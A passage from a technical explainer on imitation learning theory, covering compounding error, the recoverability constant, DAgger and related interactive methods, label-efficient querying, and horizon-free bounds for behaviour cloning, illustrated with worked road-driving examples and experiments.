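In practice, μ is hard to determine. The expert's recordings contain no wrong actions, so they don't show how well the expert would recover from one. And because μ is a maximum, a single dangerous place can make it large. Ross and colleagues reduce this problem slightly by counting only states that the learner can reach, so a cliff road that the learner never takes doesn't matter. If the learner does take that road, the bound applies the cliff's large μ to every disagreement, even one in an empty car park.

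Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) still use the constant μ in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. They prove a guarantee for language models that learn from a teacher on their own output, and one of its two terms is proportional to μH.

### Why a small μ isn't enough

A learner that never comes back after leaving the returnable road earns exactly what it would on the original road. With H = 100 and an error rate of 0.01 on the road, the gap is therefore 37.2, even though μ = 1. The expert could recover from each of the learner's errors in one step, but the learner is the one choosing the actions.

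The bound holds here. This learner is wrong at every step when it is off the road, so its disagreement rate on its own states is 0.372, and μHε is 37.2. Using the rate of 0.01 from the expert's states would give a bound of 1, which is far too low.

Suppose the learner is also trained to return to the road. If its error rate is 0.01 in every state, on or off the road, it loses a reward with probability 0.01 at each step, and the gap falls to 1. The table shows intermediate cases. All four learners have a disagreement rate of 0.01 on the expert's states.

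| Error rate off the road | Disagreement rate on the learner's own states | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.372 | 37.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.084 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from having any chance of returning to the road. If the learner picks the right action only half the time when it is off the road, the gap is already down to 1.9, because it rarely stays off the road for more than a few steps.

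A low disagreement rate on the learner's own states isn't enough either. A learner that leaves the original road at the first step and then copies the expert perfectly disagrees only once in 100 steps. It still loses all 100 rewards, because no action off the road earns anything. The bound gives 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, which matches the loss exactly. Ross and Bagnell described a driving version of this problem in 2014. If an expert whose car has gone over a cliff holds the wheel straight, a learner can make the expert very easy to imitate by driving off the cliff immediately.

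### One policy per step, and mixtures

To achieve the linear bound, a training method has to make ε small on states that depend on the policy it is still training. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods for this, and both move gradually from the expert's policy to a learned one.

Forward training learns a separate policy for each time step, in order. It trains the policy for step 1 on the starting states, then runs that policy for one step and trains the policy for step 2 on the resulting states, and so on. If the expert finishes each training episode, the policies used in training are the hybrids in the learner-first row, in order. As in Viano and colleagues' step-by-step method, each policy trains on the state distribution it will later be run on. The average training error is therefore the ε in the linear bound, apart from the usual difference between training data and new data.

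The disadvantage is that the one-minute drive needs 1,200 policies. None of them learns from the others' data, and the learner can't drive the whole minute until the last one is ready. Ross and colleagues considered this impractical for most real applications.

The other method, SMILe (stochastic mixing iterative learning), uses one mixture of policies for all steps. It starts with the expert making every decision. In round n, it trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture visits and moves a probability of α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ from the expert to this new policy. After n rounds, the expert makes a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of the decisions. At the end, SMILe removes the expert and scales up the remaining probabilities.

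As in Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration, small steps keep each mixture close to the one before. The guarantee needs a step size α of order 1/H² and on the order of H² log H rounds, which is about ten million for the one-minute drive, ignoring constants. Another weakness is that, with a practical value such as α = 0.1, the mixture gives the most weight to the first policy, which was trained only on the expert's states. That policy still makes about 11 per cent of the decisions after 20 rounds.

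### DAgger and the no-regret argument

DAgger produces a single policy that can be deterministic. In the pseudocode, E is the expert, Lᵢ is the learner in round i, and βᵢ is the share of actions the expert chooses in that round.

```
D ← empty dataset;  L₁ ← any policy
for i = 1, …, N:
    drive some episodes; at each step use E with
        probability βᵢ and Lᵢ otherwise
    ask E for its action in every state visited
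    add these pairs (state, E's action) to D
    train Lᵢ₊₁ on all of D
return the best Lᵢ on validation episodes
```

With β₁ = 1 the first round is behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, the expert never drives again after that.

On the returnable road with H = 100, the first round produces no off-road data because the expert never leaves the road. In the second round the learner drives, and about 63 per cent of its drives leave the road. On average, 37 of the 100 states in a drive are off the road. The expert labels each off-road state with the action that brings the car back, so the next learner can return.

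The proof that this works in general comes from online learning, which studies repeated decisions under changing losses. In each round an algorithm picks a policy, and only then learns the loss function for that round. Its regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an opponent chooses the losses. Ross and colleagues apply this to imitation as follows, for the version in which the learner does all the driving:

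1. Let the loss of a policy in round i be its disagreement rate with the expert on the states that Lᵢ visits. The loss of Lᵢ itself is then its disagreement rate on its own states, which is the ε that the linear bound requires.
2. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy over all N rounds, and γ_N the regret. By the definition of regret, the disagreement rates of L₁, …, L_N on their own states average at most ε_N + γ_N.
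3. At least one of the policies is no worse than the average. For that policy, the gap is at most μH(ε_N + γ_N).

Training on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best in the past rounds. This strategy has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. The number of disagreements isn't strongly convex, so the proof replaces it with a smoother loss that is, and that is never smaller. The regret then falls roughly as 1/N, so the term μHγ_N becomes a constant after on the order of μH rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

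If the expert does some of the driving, the data no longer come only from the learner's states. When the expert's share of the driving is β, this affects at most a fraction Hβ of the drives, so the resulting error disappears over the rounds as long as β shrinks quickly enough.

The guarantee covers the best of the N policies, or one picked at random at the start of each episode, but not necessarily the last. Strong convexity is also a restrictive assumption, since the loss of a deep neural network is generally not even convex in its weights. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the bound relies on how low a loss is achievable on the states the learner visits, which ε_N measures. If no policy in the learner's class can match the expert on those states, more rounds don't help.

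### The experiments of 2011

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games and on handwriting, with 20 rounds of training in each case.

In the kart race, a linear predictor kept coming off a track that floats in space. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and the learner predicted a human's steering five times a second from a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled pictures. More human laps didn't help behaviour cloning because they were all much alike and showed no recoveries. SMILe still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. The game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so each fall lost only a limited amount of time.

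In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner saw only features of the last few images and of its recent actions, and decided five times a second which of four buttons to press. The score was the average distance covered on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Each round added 5,000 labelled states.

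Behaviour cloning stopped improving here too, for a reason similar to the one on the returnable road. Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never showed what to do right next to one. All the iterative methods eventually reached such places in training and learned to get free. With DAgger, Mario covered an average of 2,980 units when the expert drove only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share halved each round. The small difference may come from Mario standing in the same spot for many steps in early rounds, which fills the dataset with near-copies. An expert who occasionally takes over frees him and produces more varied data. Learning was much slower when the expert's share shrank by only a tenth per round.

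DAgger also did better than SMILe and than SEARN, an earlier method that mixes policies in a similar way, at every SEARN mixing rate tested.

The handwriting task was to read about 6,600 words letter by letter, using the previous predicted letter as a clue to the next. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82 per cent of letters right. Giving it the previous letter as well, always the correct one in training, raised this to 83.6 per cent. DAgger, which trained on the learner's own earlier predictions, reached 85.5 per cent, and SEARN did about as well at its best setting. DAgger's gain was smaller than in the games. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, unlike a wrong turn of the wheel, which changes the whole image.

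These results show that training on the learner's own states helped, but they don't test the size of the bound. Nobody measured μ, and the theory requires on the order of μH rounds, far more than the 20 used. For a horizon H of 1,200 and μ = 10, that would be about 12,000 rounds.

### Measuring what a disagreement costs

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, whether it reduces the total reward by 100 or by 1. In 2014, Ross and Bagnell introduced AggreVaTe (aggregate values to imitate), which estimates these reductions by running the hybrids. It works as follows, restated in terms of rewards.

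```
D ← empty dataset;  L₁ ← any policy
for i = 1, …, N:
    repeat m times:
        pick a step t from 1, …, H at random
        let Lᵢ act at steps 1 to t − 1, reaching state s
        try some action a in s
        let E act at steps t + 1 to H
        q ← total reward from step t to the end
        add (s, t, a, q) to D
    train Lᵢ₊₁ on all of D to pick actions with high q
return the best Lᵢ on validation episodes
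```

As in DAgger, the expert can choose the early actions in the first round and some of them in later rounds. Since q is an unbiased estimate of Qᴱₜ(s, a) and s comes from the learner's own states, the data contain the two ingredients of the learner-first identity. A simple way to train on them is to fit a function that predicts q and then choose the action with the highest prediction.

The guarantee doesn't need μ because the data already include how much value each error loses. With a no-regret algorithm and enough data, the gap is at most H times the average shortfall per decision of the best policy in the class. The shortfall is the action value lost by not taking the best action, with the expert acting afterwards. A policy that often makes minor errors can therefore have a better guarantee than one that rarely makes errors but loses a lot of value when it does.

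This information takes a lot of driving to collect. A drive of 1,200 steps gives one estimate for one action, whereas DAgger would get 1,200 labels from it. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result.

In the reverse arrangement, the expert acts up to the random step and the learner finishes, which collects the terms of the expert-first order. The resulting policy does about as well as any policy in the class whose state distribution is close to the expert's. The allowance for a difference between the two distributions can be of order H² times that difference, so they have to be very close when the horizon H is long.

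### Counting labelled states

DAgger asks the expert to label every state of an episode. Foster and colleagues found that interaction may bring no gain over behaviour cloning when labels are counted in whole episodes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labelled states instead. Their model counts a recorded state-action pair as 1 unit of effort and an expert's answer about a state the learner reached as C units, where C is at least 1. For a person, judging an unfamiliar situation is usually more work than simply driving.

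Their algorithm, Stagger (state-wise DAgger), asks for one label per round. The learner drives an episode, the algorithm picks one of the visited states at random, the expert says what it would do there, and the learner updates immediately. The analysis assumes a deterministic expert and a finite class of B candidate policies that includes the expert's own. For the average gap, the argument takes four steps:

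1. Give each candidate a weight of 1/B. In every state, the learner draws a candidate at random according to the weights and takes its action.
2. After each label, multiply every candidate's weight by the probability it gave to the expert's action, and rescale so that the weights add up to 1. If the learner as a whole gave that action probability p, the rescaling multiplies the weight of the expert's own policy by 1/p.
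3. That weight started at 1/B and can't exceed 1, so the factors 1/p multiply to at most B, and their logarithms add up to at most log B. The chance of a disagreement at each labelled state, 1 − p, is never more than log(1/p), so these chances also add up to at most log B.
4. Each labelled state is a random one from the learner's own episode. After N labels, the disagreement rates of the N learners on their own states therefore average at most log B/N, in expectation. Following one of these learners, picked at random at the start of each episode, gives a gap of at most μH log B/N by the linear bound.

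Li and Zhang prove a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ and has log B + 2 log(1/δ) in place of log B. With a million candidates, H = 100, μ = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 2,000 labels guarantee a gap of at most 1.

If the total reward of an episode is at most R, the best known guarantee for behaviour cloning needs about R/μ times as many labelled states as Stagger's, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the example R/μ is 100, so Stagger has the better guarantee as long as getting one answer from the expert takes much less work than recording 100 pairs. If errors are unrecoverable, μ can be as large as R, in which case the advantage disappears.

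This result relies on asking for one label at a time. If the expert labels a whole episode before the learner updates, many of the labels are redundant given the first few, and the analysis gives a bound that is worse by a factor of H. It is unknown whether any method could need fewer labels than Stagger in general. But in one environment with μ = 1, every method needs on the order of H labels to reach a fixed gap, and Stagger matches this up to a factor of log B.

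In experiments on four simulated walking robots with 1,000 steps per episode, Li and Zhang replaced the weighted candidates with a neural network trained on all the labels collected so far. Stagger often needed far fewer labels than behaviour cloning to perform as well, and on several tasks it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many. For the two-legged Walker, it would still have had an advantage at a cost of C = 3. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper.

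Part of Stagger's gain may come from training on more varied states. Each of its states came from a new episode, while behaviour cloning received states in order from one recording after another, where neighbouring states are nearly alike. The theory also doesn't cover continuous actions, which the robots use. Each label requires running the learner in a new episode, and the analysis doesn't count these runs, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a public road.

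Stagger picks its states at random, but a learner can also choose when to ask the expert for help. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, in which a robot requests help in states that look new or risky. A state counts as new when several trained copies of the robot's policy disagree, and as risky when the estimated chance of completing the task is low. In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to take over. According to the survey, such corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

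### Starting from recordings

Many projects already have recordings before they can ask an expert anything. Warm-Stagger, also by Li and Zhang, first discards every candidate policy that contradicts a recording, then runs Stagger on the rest. Its gap is at most on the order of the smaller of two bounds, one for the recordings and one for the answers, and the algorithm doesn't need μ or R as inputs. The bound for the recordings may be weaker than the one for plain behaviour cloning by up to a factor of H, though Li and Zhang conjecture that this loss is avoidable.

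The combination can also do much better than either source alone. Li and Zhang construct an environment with features of both roads. The expert drives along a cliff edge, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally the car moves at random to a safe slope, and the expert drives back to the edge. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area. The expert could leave the rest area at once but never goes there, so no recording shows how to leave.

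A cloned learner gets stuck in the rest area unless it has seen nearly every state on the slope. Stagger alone starts with no knowledge and keeps falling off the cliff, so it learns about the edge very slowly. Warm-Stagger learns about the edge from recordings, reaches the rest area without falling, and asks the expert once how to leave. With S states, it matches the expert at a cost of order S + C, up to logarithmic factors. Behaviour cloning can still have a gap of order H at a cost of order HS, and so can Stagger at a cost of order HSC. Because the learner can't recover from a fall, μ is of order H here and the linear bound gives no useful guarantee. Warm-Stagger does better because of its one question in the rest area, the only place where recovery was possible but the learner didn't know how.

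In a simulation with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and a horizon of 100, behaviour cloning still did poorly after its recordings had covered 80 per cent of the slope. Warm-Stagger's performance depended on how many recorded pairs it started with. With 200, it still had to take the risk of exploring the edge itself, while with 3,200 it improved as soon as it began querying the expert.

The differences were smaller on the walking robots. Li and Zhang gave every method the same budget and let Warm-Stagger take an eighth, a quarter or a half of its labels from recordings. When an answer used as much of the budget as a recorded pair, Warm-Stagger did about as well as Stagger, and better on Ant. When an answer used twice as much, Warm-Stagger did best on all four tasks with a suitable share of recordings, but that share was known only after trying all three.

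## What is lost by bounding each step separately?

Both identities are exact, so when a bound is far above the real gap, the excess comes from how the proof bounds their terms. The quadratic and linear bounds take a worst case at each step separately and add the results. If many errors fall in the same episode, this sum can count the same lost rewards repeatedly. It also ignores that errors in opposite directions cancel.

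### Errors that come together

Two hypothetical learners drive the original road, where a car that leaves never returns, with a horizon of 100 steps. Both disagree with the expert in 1 per cent of the expert's states. The first never errs in clear weather but errs at every step in fog, and one drive in 100 is foggy from start to finish. The second errs independently with probability 0.01 at each step, whatever the weather.

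The fog learner loses all 100 rewards in one drive out of 100, so its gap is 1. The second learner makes at least one error in 63 per cent of drives, and its gap is 37.2. For both learners, the quadratic bound H²ε is 100, and the sharper version that counts only the remaining rewards is 50.5.

The expert-first identity shows where the excess comes from. Suppose the expert has driven through fog up to step t. The right action earns 1, but the learner then takes over and leaves the road at the next step, so the right action is worth only 1 in total and the wrong one is worth 0. Each of the 100 terms is therefore 0.01 × 1, and they add up to the true gap of 1. The stepwise bound replaces the factor of 1 in each term with H − t + 1, as if the learner would drive perfectly after a single right action.

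A better bound for this learner counts bad episodes instead of bad steps. Let ρ be the probability that an episode contains at least one disagreement, and suppose the total reward always lies between 0 and R. As in Syed and Schapire's proof, only episodes with a disagreement add to the gap, and each adds at most R. Therefore

**J(E) − J(L) ≤ R × ρ.**

Their proof then replaces ρ with its upper limit Hε, which discards all information about clustering. For a given ε, ρ can range from ε to Hε, but never exceeds 1. The held-out recordings used to measure ε can also be used to measure ρ, by counting those in which the learner would have chosen differently at least once.

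| Learner | Drives with an error (ρ) | H²ε | R × ρ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong throughout one drive in 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent errors | 0.634 | 100 | 63.4 | 37.2 |
| Wrong only at the last step of every drive | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

In the last row, the episode bound is as loose as the quadratic one because it does not depend on when the error happens. The earlier bound based on the time of the first disagreement, Σₜ fₜ(H − t + 1), equals the gap in all three rows.

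None of these bounds accounts for recovery. On the returnable road, a learner with an error rate of 0.01 in every state has a gap of 1, but R × ρ is still 63.4. The linear bound μHε is exact in this case.

### Errors that cancel

Cancellation matters most when the expert acts at random. Suppose the road forks at the first step and the expert flips a fair coin. The left branch earns 1 at each of the 100 steps and the right branch earns nothing, so the expert averages 50. A learner watches 100 recordings and then turns left as often as the expert did in them. If the expert turned left in 54 recordings, the learner averages 54, which is 4 more than the expert, and if the expert turned left in 46, the learner averages 4 less. Averaged over all possible sets of recordings, the gap is exactly 0.

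A stepwise bound uses the total variation distance between the two policies' choices, which is 0.04 in both cases, so it allows a loss of up to 4 even when the learner has done better than the expert. The problem gets worse with more actions. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that with A actions and N recordings, the total variation distance shrinks only as √(A/N), even if there is just one state, whereas the disagreement rate for a deterministic expert shrinks as 1/N. The bound therefore makes random experts look much harder to imitate than deterministic ones.

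They proved that, on average, random experts are hardly any harder when the number of states S is finite. Their learner, Mimic-Emp, copies the observed frequencies of the expert's actions in every state and time step that appears in the recordings, and picks uniformly at random elsewhere. Its expected gap is at most of the order of

min(H, SH² log N/N).

This is larger than the rate for a deterministic expert by a factor of log N, and it doesn't depend on the number of actions. The lower bound of order SH²/N for deterministic experts applies here too, so no method can do much better in the worst case.

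The proof avoids comparing action probabilities in recorded states. It uses a coupling, which means running two random processes with shared random events so that they stay identical for as long as possible. Rajaraman and colleagues introduce two imaginary policies for this purpose:

1. Put the recordings in some order. The first imaginary policy looks up its current state and time step, and repeats the action from the first recording that contains them. If no recording does, it picks at random. Averaged over the possible sets of recordings, it earns the same as Mimic-Emp. At the fork, for instance, it always turns left or always turns right, depending on the first recording, and averages 50.
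2. The second imaginary policy does the same, except that it asks the expert for a fresh action when no recording helps. Every action it takes is then a draw from the expert's own probabilities, so on average it earns exactly J(E).
3. The two policies act identically until an episode reaches a state that the recordings lack at that step. The expected gap is therefore at most H times the probability of reaching such a state, which is at most of the order of SH log N/N.

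Multiplying by H gives the result. The learner's sampling errors in recorded states cancel in the first two steps, before the proof takes a worst case.

This holds only on average, however, and someone who trains a single learner gets just one set of recordings. At the fork, a learner trained on a typical set of 100 recordings ends up about 5 rewards above or below the expert.

### A guarantee for whole episodes

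Foster and colleagues built a theory of behaviour cloning on whole episodes that covers both kinds of expert and large classes of policies, such as neural networks. The learner chooses from a class Π of candidate policies. The main results assume realizability, which here means that the expert's own policy is one of the candidates. From n recorded episodes, the learner picks the policy π with the smallest log loss,

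Σᵢ Σₜ log[1/πₜ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)],

where sᵢₜ and aᵢₜ are the state and action at step t of recording i. Developers train language models to predict the next word with the same loss. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, and the environment's own probabilities are the same for every candidate. The learner therefore picks the policy that makes the recorded episodes, taken as wholes, most likely.

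The theory measures the remaining error by the squared Hellinger distance between the episodes the two policies produce,

D² = Σ (√P_E(o) − √P_L(o))²,

where the sum runs over all possible episodes o, and P_E(o) and P_L(o) are their probabilities under the expert and the learner. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 2 if the policies have no possible episode in common. Standard results on maximum likelihood imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

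D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where |Π| is the number of candidates. The horizon doesn't appear, because each episode counts as one observation however long it is.

For a deterministic expert, three steps lead from this distance to the gap:

1. The gap is at most R × ρ, as above. Here the expert drives, and ρ is the chance that the learner would have chosen differently at least once.
2. Now let the learner drive. An episode in which it departs from a deterministic expert is one that the expert never produces, so P_E(o) is 0 and the episode adds its full probability to D². The chance of a disagreement is therefore at most D². Foster and colleagues use the weaker limit of 4D², which changes only the constant.
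3. The chance of at least one disagreement is the same whoever drives, because the two policies go through the same states until they first disagree.

The third step replaces the change of state distribution that makes the stepwise proofs difficult. The learner that never returns to the returnable road disagrees with the expert in 1 per cent of the expert's states and 37 per cent of its own. But the share of episodes with at least one disagreement is 63 per cent whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions.

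With the constants of Foster and colleagues, the result is

**J(E) − J(L) ≤ 4R × D² ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.**

With a million candidates, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 recordings are enough to guarantee a gap of at most 1. Using the limit of D² in step 2 would reduce this to about 3,400.

This rate requires the squared distance. A bound of R times the total variation distance between episodes follows directly from the definitions, but that distance generally shrinks only as 1/√n.

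### Why the older analysis had an extra factor of H

The older argument for behaviour cloning combines two inequalities. The trained learner's disagreement rate ε is at most of the order of log|Π|/n, and the gap is at most RHε. Together they bound the gap by the order of RH log|Π|/n, which is larger by a factor of H. Foster and colleagues note that neither inequality can be improved by itself, and that this holds for the first even with only two candidate policies.

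The two worst cases can't happen together, though. The first inequality is tight when errors cluster, as with the fog learner. If one drive in n is foggy, the recordings may well contain no fog, and the learner can be wrong throughout foggy drives. The second inequality is tight when the errors are spread over many drives. But a learner that errs in most drives contradicts most of the recordings, so training would have rejected it.

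If every candidate is deterministic, this argument becomes a short proof that doesn't need the log loss. A candidate that would disagree with the expert in a fraction ρ of episodes matches all n recordings with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). By a union bound, the probability that any candidate with ρ above log(|Π|/δ)/n matches them all is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that matches all the recordings has a gap of at most R log(|Π|/δ)/n.

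Foster and colleagues include this case but warn that it is fragile. If training leaves an average disagreement rate of ε′ on the recordings, the gap can be of order RHε′, whereas a log loss ε′ above the minimum adds only order Rε′. This comparison favours the log loss partly because ε′ is an average per step for the disagreement rate but a total per episode for the log loss. The log loss also works for random policies and is much easier to minimise in practice.

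### Policies that share parameters across steps

The bound can still depend on the horizon H through |Π|. If the policy is a network that uses the same weights at every step, log|Π| need not grow with H. When it doesn't, the rewards determine how the bound depends on H. If each reward is between 0 and 1, R is at most H, and the bound grows linearly with H. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, R is 1 and the bound doesn't depend on H.

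If each time step has its own policy, log|Π| is the sum of H terms, one per step. The bound then grows as H² when there are rewards at every step, which agrees with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues.

In the ditch problem with 999 recordings, the average gap was about 55 because the expert's action in a state could change from step to step. If the expert instead always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner knows this, a visit at any step reveals the action for all steps. The recordings contain 99,900 decisions, so a rare state, with probability 0.001 per step, appears about 100 times on average. The chance that it never appears is below 10⁻⁴³, which makes the gap practically zero.

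The comparison with interactive imitation changes in the same way. For a version of DAgger that uses the log loss, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the order of μ/n times the sum of log|Πₜ| over the steps, where Πₜ contains the candidates' rules for step t and μ is the recoverability constant. Logarithmic factors aside, this leaves two cases:

| | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each step | R log\|Π\|/n | μ log\|Π\|/n |
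| Same parameters at every step | R log\|Π\|/n | μH log\|Π\|/n |

Interaction improves the guarantee by a factor of R/μ when the policies are separate, but when they share parameters and R = H, it helps only if μ is below 1. Foster and colleagues consider the shared-parameter case the important one because nearly all practical work on imitation uses shared parameters.

### Could a better interactive method do more?

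Comparing two upper bounds cannot settle whether some other interactive method would beat behaviour cloning, but Foster and colleagues show that none does in the worst case. For every n and H, they construct a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, in which every method, including those that query the expert or know the environment's dynamics, has an expected gap of at least order H/n.

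A version of the fog example shows how this can happen. One drive in n takes place in fog, the two candidates differ only in fog, and a wrong action there loses one reward without affecting the rest of the drive. A learner that sees n drives meets no fog with probability about 0.37. It then has to guess which candidate is the expert, and half the time it picks the wrong one and loses H rewards in every foggy drive. The expected gap is about 0.18 × H/n. An interactive learner faces the same gap, because however many questions it asks, it can't make fog appear.

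### Random experts and variance

When the expert acts at random, ρ is no longer useful, because even a perfect copy of the expert often picks a different action from the expert. For this case, Foster and colleagues return to the learner-first identity but keep the terms of each episode together. For an episode with states sₜ and actions aₜ, let

Δ = Σₜ [Qᴱₜ(sₜ, E) − Qᴱₜ(sₜ, aₜ)].

The gap is the average of Δ over the learner's episodes. Over the expert's episodes, the average of Δ is 0 because the expert's better and worse draws balance out. The terms at different steps are uncorrelated there, so the variance of Δ is the sum of the average squared terms, written σ². The Hellinger distance limits how much the average of Δ can change between the expert's episodes and the learner's. The change is at most the square root of the product of D² and the mean of Δ² under the two policies.

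Most of the work goes into showing that Δ² can't be too large in the learner's episodes. A simple argument allows Δ to reach H times the largest effect of a single action. The full proof uses the fact that, in the expert's episodes, the running total rarely exceeds R by more than a logarithmic factor, and it cuts the sum off when it does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is then at most of the order of

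**√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R log n × log(|Π|/δ)/n.**

A deterministic expert has σ² = 0, which leaves only the second term, the earlier bound with an extra log n.

At the fork, one coin flip decides between 100 rewards and none, so the expert's total is always 50 above or below its average, and σ² is 2,500. With 100 recordings, √(σ²/n) is 5, the typical gap we found above. Suppose instead that the expert flips a new coin at each of the 100 steps, with a single reward at stake each time. The expert still averages 50 rewards, but σ² is 100 × 0.5² = 25. A learner that estimates one frequency from all 10,000 flips has a typical gap of 0.5.

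σ² is at most the variance of the expert's total reward, which is at most R², so the bound does not depend explicitly on the horizon if R is fixed. With a reward at every step, σ² can be of order H², and the number of recordings needed to reach a fixed gap can grow as H². That number grows only as H if no single action changes the expected reward by more than a constant in either direction.

The dependence on σ² is unavoidable. For any value of σ² between H and H², Foster and colleagues construct a problem with three states and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, has a gap of at least order √(σ²/n) with probability at least 1/8. The faster rate of Rajaraman and colleagues is consistent with this because it applies to the average gap, where lucky sets of recordings make up for unlucky ones. Foster and colleagues suspect that averaging gives a faster rate only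 when there are few enough states and actions to copy the frequencies directly.

### Does the horizon matter in experiments?

Foster and colleagues trained learners with the log loss on four tasks and varied the horizon. Each learner had the same type of network as the expert but started from random weights. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total reward stayed the same at every horizon. Under the theory, the horizon should then have no effect as long as the expert's policy doesn't become more complex.

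In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the gap for a given number of recordings was about the same at horizons from 50 to 500. In the Atari game Beamrider, the gap shrank slightly as the horizon grew, possibly because longer episodes contain more state-action pairs.

In the other two tasks, the gap grew with the horizon. It grew slightly in a simple driving game, where the learner had to avoid obstacles and reach a goal, and clearly in a language task, where a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues used the size of the experts' weights as a rough measure of complexity. The weights were larger for longer bracket sequences, and increased much less with the horizon in the driving game. This fits the theory, in which a more complex expert requires a larger class Π, but the size of the weights is only indirect evidence.

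They also checked what predicts performance during a single Walker2d training run with 500 recordings of 500 steps each. The estimated Hellinger distance and the log loss on held-out recordings both tracked the reward well. When they trained with the squared error instead, some versions of the learner had nearly the same held-out error but very different rewards. The final performance was similar with both losses.

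The Walker2d result agrees with the predicted pattern, but the theorem doesn't explain it. The robot's actions are continuous, and a learner that draws them from a normal distribution has zero probability of exactly matching a deterministic expert. Every episode therefore contains a disagreement, so ρ is 1 and the bound is no better than R. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) both raise this objection. The second paper restores a useful guarantee by mapping the actions to a finite set of values.

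### What is left for interaction?

In an early version of the paper, Foster and colleagues concluded that the gap between behaviour cloning and interactive imitation is "not fundamental". In the published version, they call it "smaller than previously thought", limit the claim to realizable experts, and add that the conclusion could change if the problem has geometric structure or the learner cannot represent the expert. They also say the practical benefits of interaction are probably real, but the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

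They give examples in which interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one with only two steps, the expert chooses its first action by a very complicated random rule, but a simple second action can repair any first one. A cloned learner that has to pick one of the candidate policies needs enough recordings to learn the complicated rule. DAgger can get the first action wrong, learn the repair, and match the expert after a few episodes. In another, one state reveals which candidate is the expert, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits that state can identify the expert almost at once. DAgger doesn't look for such states, so it does no better than behaviour cloning in this example.

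The result also depends on counting whole episodes. Li and Zhang showed that labelling one state at a time can reduce the labelling that interaction requires by up to a factor of R/μ, even when the policy is the same at every step.

Interaction matters far more if the expert's actions contain errors that the learner shouldn't copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step, while the learner has to match the expert without the noise. Suppose any wrong action takes the car off the original road. With η = 0.05 and a horizon of 100, fewer than 1 per cent of recordings still show the car on the road at the last step, so they contain very little about how to drive the last part of the road. An interactive learner can stay on the road by itself and ask for advice at every step.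 The advice is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the learner can average out the noise over repeated answers.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the noise multiplies the number of recordings that behaviour cloning needs by about (1 − η)^(−H−2). At a horizon of 100, this factor is 187 for η = 0.05 and nearly 8 billion for η = 0.2. They also give an interactive method for a deterministic expert. The number of episodes it needs doesn't depend on the horizon, provided that η isn't too large and no single wrong action is too likely.

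They tested the idea on a small language model that learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. With a clean expert, behaviour cloning learned fastest. In the noisy version, each token had a 20 per cent chance of corruption until the first error, and every later token was random. Behaviour cloning learned nothing in this version, while their interactive method reached perfect accuracy.

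For clean experts, a test on larger language models supports the original result. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) improved a model by reinforcement learning and used it as the expert. The learner started from the same model before that training, so it could certainly represent the expert. On number puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, behaviour cloning with the log loss matched the expert. On-policy distillation, in which the expert scores text written by the learner, was neither more accurate nor faster. When Zhang and colleagues cloned a much stronger model from a different family on one of the mathematics sets, the learner fell well short of it.

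## What if the learner cannot represent the expert?

Foster and colleagues' horizon-free bounds assume realizability, which means that one of the learner's candidate policies matches the expert. If none does, the problem is misspecified. This is common in practice because the learner may have a smaller network than the expert, a different body or a worse view of the road.

The short proof for deterministic candidates assumes that the expert's policy is one of them. Each recording rules out the candidates that contradict it, but never the expert's policy. If that policy isn't among the candidates, enough recordings can rule out all of them. The learner then has to pick a candidate that contradicts some recordings, and the proof no longer limits the gap between the learner and the expert.

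### An error that more data does not remove

The two identities still hold, since they don't depend on what the learner can represent, but their terms can no longer all shrink to zero. Suppose that in 2 per cent of steps on the original road, the right choice between two actions depends on a hand signal that the learner's camera can't pick up. The learner has to guess in those steps, so its error rate stays at 0.01 however many recordings it gets. With a horizon of 100, the gap stays at 37.2, whereas a learner with the same weakness in every state of the returnable road has a gap of only 1.

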